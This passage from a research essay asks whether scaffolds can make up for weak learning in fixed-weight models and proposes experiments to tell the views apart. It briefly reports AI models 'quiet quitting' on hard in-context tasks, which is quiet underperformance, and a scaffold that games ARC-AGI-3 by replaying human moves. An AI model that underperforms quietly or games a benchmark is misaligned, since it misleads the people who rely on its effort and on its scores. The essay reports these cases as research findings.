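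A reader offered a system called GLA as a counterexample because a published graph showed it far ahead of its teacher. But the graph covered only the teacher's first 31 attempts, and the reader came to agree that GLA had probably trained on later ones, when the teacher was much better. The reader also cited OmniRL, a system that trained on a large variety of computer-generated tasks and then improved at standard tasks it had never seen, though it did not do better than good agents trained specifically for those tasks. OmniRL is better evidence of learning to learn, but only on small problems with a limited set of actions.

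Another reader built a small network that imitates a rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The rule favours machines that have paid well and those it has seldom tried. The network trained on sequences of 50 choices but kept learning correctly up to the hundredth, which shows that a fixed-weight network can run a learning procedure for longer than it did in training. But this procedure only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than building one concept on another. These experiments therefore show that simple learning rules can run in activations, but not whether anything like a deep Q network can.

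### Tests on unfamiliar material

*CL-bench* comes closer to the linear algebra test, because its tasks depend on invented material. When the researchers withheld the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about legal and regulatory rules, but most solved fewer than 15% of those about invented mathematical formalisms. Byrnes would expect this pattern if the legal rules resemble things models already know and the formalisms do not, although the mathematics may just be harder.

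The kinds of mistake also fit his account. Better models were less likely to ignore relevant parts of the document, but every model misapplied something in it in 60% to 66% of its failed answers. Setting GPT-5.1 to write out longer reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

These models were from late 2025, and the strict scoring exaggerates their difficulties. The documents were also short, averaging about 10,000 tokens, so they test whether a model can learn a new set of rules more than whether it can learn many concepts that build on one another. Some failures may come from a lack of effort. Petty (2026) describes models "quiet quitting" on hard tasks specified only in the context window, which people can miss if they don't read the full output.

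Training experiments support Byrnes's premise that new ideas depend on earlier ones. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), researchers trained a small model further on textbooks about the background to some new documents, which raised its score on the background topics from 44% to 55%. Learning the prerequisites helped the model draw inferences from the new material, while loosely related knowledge helped more with recalling facts. But when the amount of text was held equal, training on this extra knowledge was not consistently better than training on reworded versions of the new material. The model learned all of it through weight updates, so the experiment does not show whether reading the prerequisites in context would have worked.

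A model trained only on old texts is the closest thing to a model with a whole subject missing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Digital computers did not exist then, so a modern programming language should be completely new to it.

Levine and colleagues showed a series of models trained on old text a few randomly chosen Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They compared the results with those of models of the same design trained on text from the web. The old-text models did far worse, but improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive one, the model was given a function that encodes a message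 by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but the evidence is weak because the model had 100 attempts to find a one-character change. Even if it had made the right change only 1% of the time, it would have had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

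The failures are also weak evidence for Byrnes's view. The models saw a handful of examples instead of a textbook, and had been trained on badly scanned pages. In a separate test, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some later text also got through the filters, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Linear algebra was an established subject by 1930, so Byrnes's test can't be applied to talkie in its original form, and talkie is much too small for us to infer much about the strongest models from its results.

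## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The linear algebra test would check one prediction about fixed-weight models, but nobody has run it. No experiment could settle the whole dispute. Even if everyone knew how every model would score in every scaffold, Barack and Jaegle could still disagree with their critics about which system the word "intelligence" should refer to.

Experiments can show whether a loop of tools, notes and tests can substitute for a better learning algorithm, on which tasks, and what resources it needs. Optimists about scaffolds expect it to work on most tasks, while sceptics expect it to fall short wherever the system has to learn something new.

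### Why credit can't simply be divided

An invented example shows why no single percentage of an agent's success can be credited to the scaffold.

| | Poor scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% |

A developer who moves from the weak model in the poor scaffold to the strong model in the good one gains 50 points, but how much each change seems to contribute depends on which she makes first. If she changes the scaffold first, it seems to contribute 30 points and the model 20. If she changes the model first, it seems to contribute 40 points and the scaffold 10. She could average the two answers, but that would only be a convention for dividing the gain.

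In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin described the same problem with genes and environments. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of brick and mortar.

Researchers often avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in results goes with each factor. This method, analysis of variance, splits each score into parts:

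$$\text{score}=\text{overall average}+\text{model effect}+\text{scaffold effect}+\text{interaction}$$

In the example, the overall average is 50. The weak model averages 15 points below that and the poor scaffold 10 points below, so together they would score 25 if the two effects simply added. They actually score 20, so the interaction is −5. Squaring each effect and averaging over the four combinations gives 225 for models, 100 for scaffolds and 25 for interactions, or 64%, 29% and 7% of the total.

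Lewontin objected that such shares describe only the sample. The table shows the effect of replacing the poor scaffold with a broken one in which both models score zero, or of replacing the weak model with one that scores zero in both scaffolds.

| Sample | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Broken scaffold replaces the poor one | 3% | 95% | 3% |
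| Hopeless model replaces the weak one | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The strong model in the good scaffold scores 70% in all three samples. Lewontin therefore wanted researchers to study the results of every combination, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. He made an exception for effects that add up. If a scaffold gives every model the same benefit, its effect doesn't depend on which models are in the sample.

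Real agents may come close to this exception. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to particular pairings. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, models accounted for 81% of the variation, scaffolds for 14% and pairings for 5%, although the scaffolds' share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

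The interaction may be larger than it looks, because interactions tend to look small when a sample covers a narrow range, as Lewontin warned. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so leaderboards contain few poorly matched pairs. One exception is a scaffold from the company EPAM, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%.

In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and the measurable factor behind it. The same caution applies to scaffolds. One product's ten-point lead over another could come from any part of the first product, so a useful experiment has to change the parts separately.

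### Run every model in every scaffold

The most direct experiment would be to fill in a larger version of the invented table, running each combination several times and giving all of them the same budget. Ideally, the models would have the same size and training data and differ only in how they learned. Otherwise, a stronger model may do better because it has more knowledge.

Optimists predict that the gap between the better and the worse learner will shrink as scaffolds improve, as it does in the invented table, and eventually close. Sceptics predict that it will remain, especially on hard tasks. A better scaffold can even widen the gap. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, a scaffold with worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, although the usual gap was only one task.

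Reruns show how much of a gap could be due to chance. Equal budgets are harder to arrange. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) points out that independent attempts use much less text than attempts that build on earlier ones, so a system can make five to seven times as many independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts therefore favours the loop that builds on earlier attempts.

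Liu and Han have come closest to this experiment. They tested seven models with three scaffolds and repeated the runs, but they equalised budgets only by cutting finished attempts short, and their models differed in much more than the learning algorithm. Sceptics should reconsider if the worse learner caught up on many kinds of task when both learners had the best scaffold and the same budget, and optimists should reconsider if the gap stayed the same however good the scaffold became.

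### Remove or scramble the feedback

If feedback makes up for weak learning, removing it should worsen performance. Researchers can withhold the feedback or replace it with a placebo that looks similar but carries no useful information. Because a feedback loop also gives a model extra attempts, they need a control that uses the same compute for fresh attempts without feedback. Optimists predict that accurate feedback will outperform these controls, especially for weaker models, while sceptics predict that much of the benefit will remain without it.

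Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, stopped three coding agents from running project code on 200 software repairs. Claude Code's success rate fell only from 64% to 63%, and it used less than half as many tokens. Feedback had little opportunity to help on these tasks, because the two commercial agents finished most repairs with a single edit whether or not they could run the code, and when they failed, their edits had usually passed the tests they chose to run.

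In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) chose a total of 290 harder cases across three very small models. Eight earlier attempts had failed in each case, and İşcan then gave each method four more.

| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic filler | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from the tests | 26 |
| Only the original problem | 26 |

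The facts helped only enough to cancel the harm from showing the model its failed code. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar harm in six small models, which became more likely to repeat a faulty command after seeing it fail.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared real feedback with a placebo in a loop where models wrote tests to catch faulty programs. The real feedback listed which programs each test had caught, and the placebo shuffled that list. Final scores with the two kinds of feedback differed by less than 2 points in all four comparisons. But the real feedback identified the programs only by meaningless labels, so even accurate information gave the models little to reason about.

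Other loops clearly need their feedback. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a model designed what a learning agent would observe and be rewarded for. On one puzzle, independent designs had an average success rate of 2.1%, while the best design from a loop of testing and revision reached 97%. Comparing an average with a best result favors the loop, but even the best of 30 independent designs fell far short of 97%. By contrast, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple sampling methods matched or beat elaborate loops in four other areas when budgets were equal.

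Which version the loop keeps may matter more than how much feedback it gives the model. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models revise prompts and short programs with missing rules that the models could mostly learn only from feedback. Revising the best version so far, instead of the original each time, raised accuracy on held-out cases by 24 percentage points on average. On three of the tasks, using a larger model to write the revisions brought no clear gain. These results favour the optimists, although most of the tasks were designed to reward accumulating rules.

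The results most relevant to substitution come from *ExecCritic* (2026), which varied the quality of the tests available to a weaker and a stronger model repairing software.

| | No added tests | Tests by GPT-5.6 | The benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |

Better feedback helped both models by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about 20 points. Qwen did worse, at 57.3%, with tests it had written itself.

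Researchers have run most parts of this test, but the placebo experiments used small models and short tasks. An optimist should reconsider if scrambled feedback worked as well as accurate, detailed feedback on problems that capable models can't solve at first. A sceptic should reconsider if accurate feedback let a weak learner do as well as a strong one given the same feedback.

### Move the scaffold to unfamiliar tasks

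A scaffold can contain the answers to the tasks its designers used to develop it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the grid games, describes an extreme case, a scaffold that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. To rule out built-in answers, researchers can freeze a finished scaffold and test it on tasks with new rules. Optimists predict that the scaffold will keep most of its advantage on these tasks, while sceptics predict that the advantage will largely disappear.

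Researchers should also count how many problems the system solves at least once in many attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Elicitation or Expansion?*, 2026) distinguish scaffolds that make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve from those that let it solve new ones. They had a coding agent rewrite the scaffold of a model with 20 billion weights. On a set of legal cases, this model beat a 120-billion-weight version in the original scaffold by 16 points when each had one attempt per problem. With 64 attempts, the smaller model solved 56% of the problems and the larger one 60%, so the new scaffold had mainly improved reliability.

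Rewriting the scaffold sometimes also extended the range of problems the model could solve. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a model was asked to name the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The rewritten scaffold used a name it had just found as its second search, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But when the team tested the rewritten text-classification scaffold on three new datasets, the model solved fewer problems in 64 attempts on each dataset than it had with the original scaffold.

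Other transfers have gone better. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an agent solved 56.8% of 22 programming tasks before any tuning. After tuning on some of the tasks, it solved 54.5% with GEPA and 68.2% with Meta-Harness. GEPA's loss was less than one task, so only Meta-Harness's gain is noteworthy. Scaffolds can also transfer between models. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%.

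Transferring a scaffold to a different kind of work is harder. *VERSE* (2026) reports that a transferred scaffold can do worse than a blank one because it contains routines and fixes from its old field. The system's notes and tools for diagnosing failures carried over better, which suggests that a method of improvement may be more general than the scaffold it produces.

Existing studies have tested transfer to similar tasks fairly well, but transfer to new kinds of work much less. A sceptic should reconsider if a single unchanged scaffold let a weak model solve problems in several unfamiliar fields that it could not otherwise solve in any number of attempts. If good scaffolds repeatedly lost their advantage when the field changed, an optimist should reconsider.

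### Let the system build its own scaffold

Human designers build what they have learned into a scaffold. To test a system without this help, researchers could give a fixed-weight model a bare loop, a set of practice problems and a budget, and let it write the rest of the scaffold. A control group would use the same budget for extra attempts with an unchanged scaffold. Optimists predict that the system will keep finding improvements that work on new problems, while sceptics predict that progress will soon stop at a level set by the model.

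No current model can start without human help, because its training text includes scaffolds that people wrote. People also choose the practice problems and write the checker, which may be the hardest part. An experiment can at least hold all of these constant while varying the model.

The held-out games study came close to this design and found an average gain too small to distinguish from zero. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) added a control with a fixed scaffold and found clear benefits from automatic changes, but it used public games. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents as requested. The best builder averaged only 19.1 on creating agents and 31.6 on editing them. Builders often fitted their agents to the examples they could see, and those agents failed on other examples.

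These results favour the sceptics so far, but they come from short efforts. A sceptic should reconsider if a system with fixed weights improved its scaffold through many rounds and kept getting better at new kinds of problem. An optimist should reconsider if such systems always levelled off early and only a better-trained model could restart progress.

### Follow two copies through long experience

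Testing the claim about open-ended growth would require a longer experiment. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same work for months. Both copies could save notes, programs and tests, but one would have fixed weights and the other would update its weights. At regular intervals, they would freeze both copies and test them on familiar tasks, on new tasks and on a subject missing from their original training, as in the linear algebra test.

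One test would compare two copies of a model, one with fixed weights that relies on notes and feedback, and one whose weights are updated by training. Optimists about scaffolding predict that the two will improve at similar rates, while sceptics predict that the fixed copy will do well on familiar tasks but gradually stop improving on new ones. The trend matters more than the score at any one time, since a few good notes can produce an early lead. Both copies need equal computation, including any used for training, and access to the same teachers.

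Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) ran a short version of this test in *Continual-ARC*. Over 200 rounds, their agents were given 25 kinds of grid puzzle, and each kind returned several times with new grids. Wrong answers and requests for examples used up a budget. The researchers then measured how much less of the budget each system learned to use, compared with the same system without memory.

| Qwen3.5-9B with | Saved on familiar kinds of puzzle | Saved on new kinds |
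|---|---|---|
| A library of programs, one for each kind | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

On familiar puzzles, the agent's ordinary notes saved nothing, but the program library did slightly better than weight updates, much as notes had beaten weight updates in the earlier comparison of agents doing repeated work. On new kinds of puzzle, only weight updates saved much, as sceptics would expect.

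But the updated model had learned to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had been given expert instructions. Letting the same teacher write Qwen's notes did not produce a comparable gain on new puzzles, so access to a teacher doesn't fully explain the difference. However, Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which don't need a stronger teacher, and neither succeeded. The experiment supports changing the weights when a better model is available to copy, but it doesn't show whether a system could improve this way by itself.

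A test of two hundred puzzles is also much shorter than months of work. An optimist should reconsider if a system that updated its weights from its own experience kept improving on new tasks after a copy with fixed weights had stopped, even though the copy had good notes and an equal budget. If the copy instead kept pace for months and also mastered the missing subject, a sceptic should reconsider.
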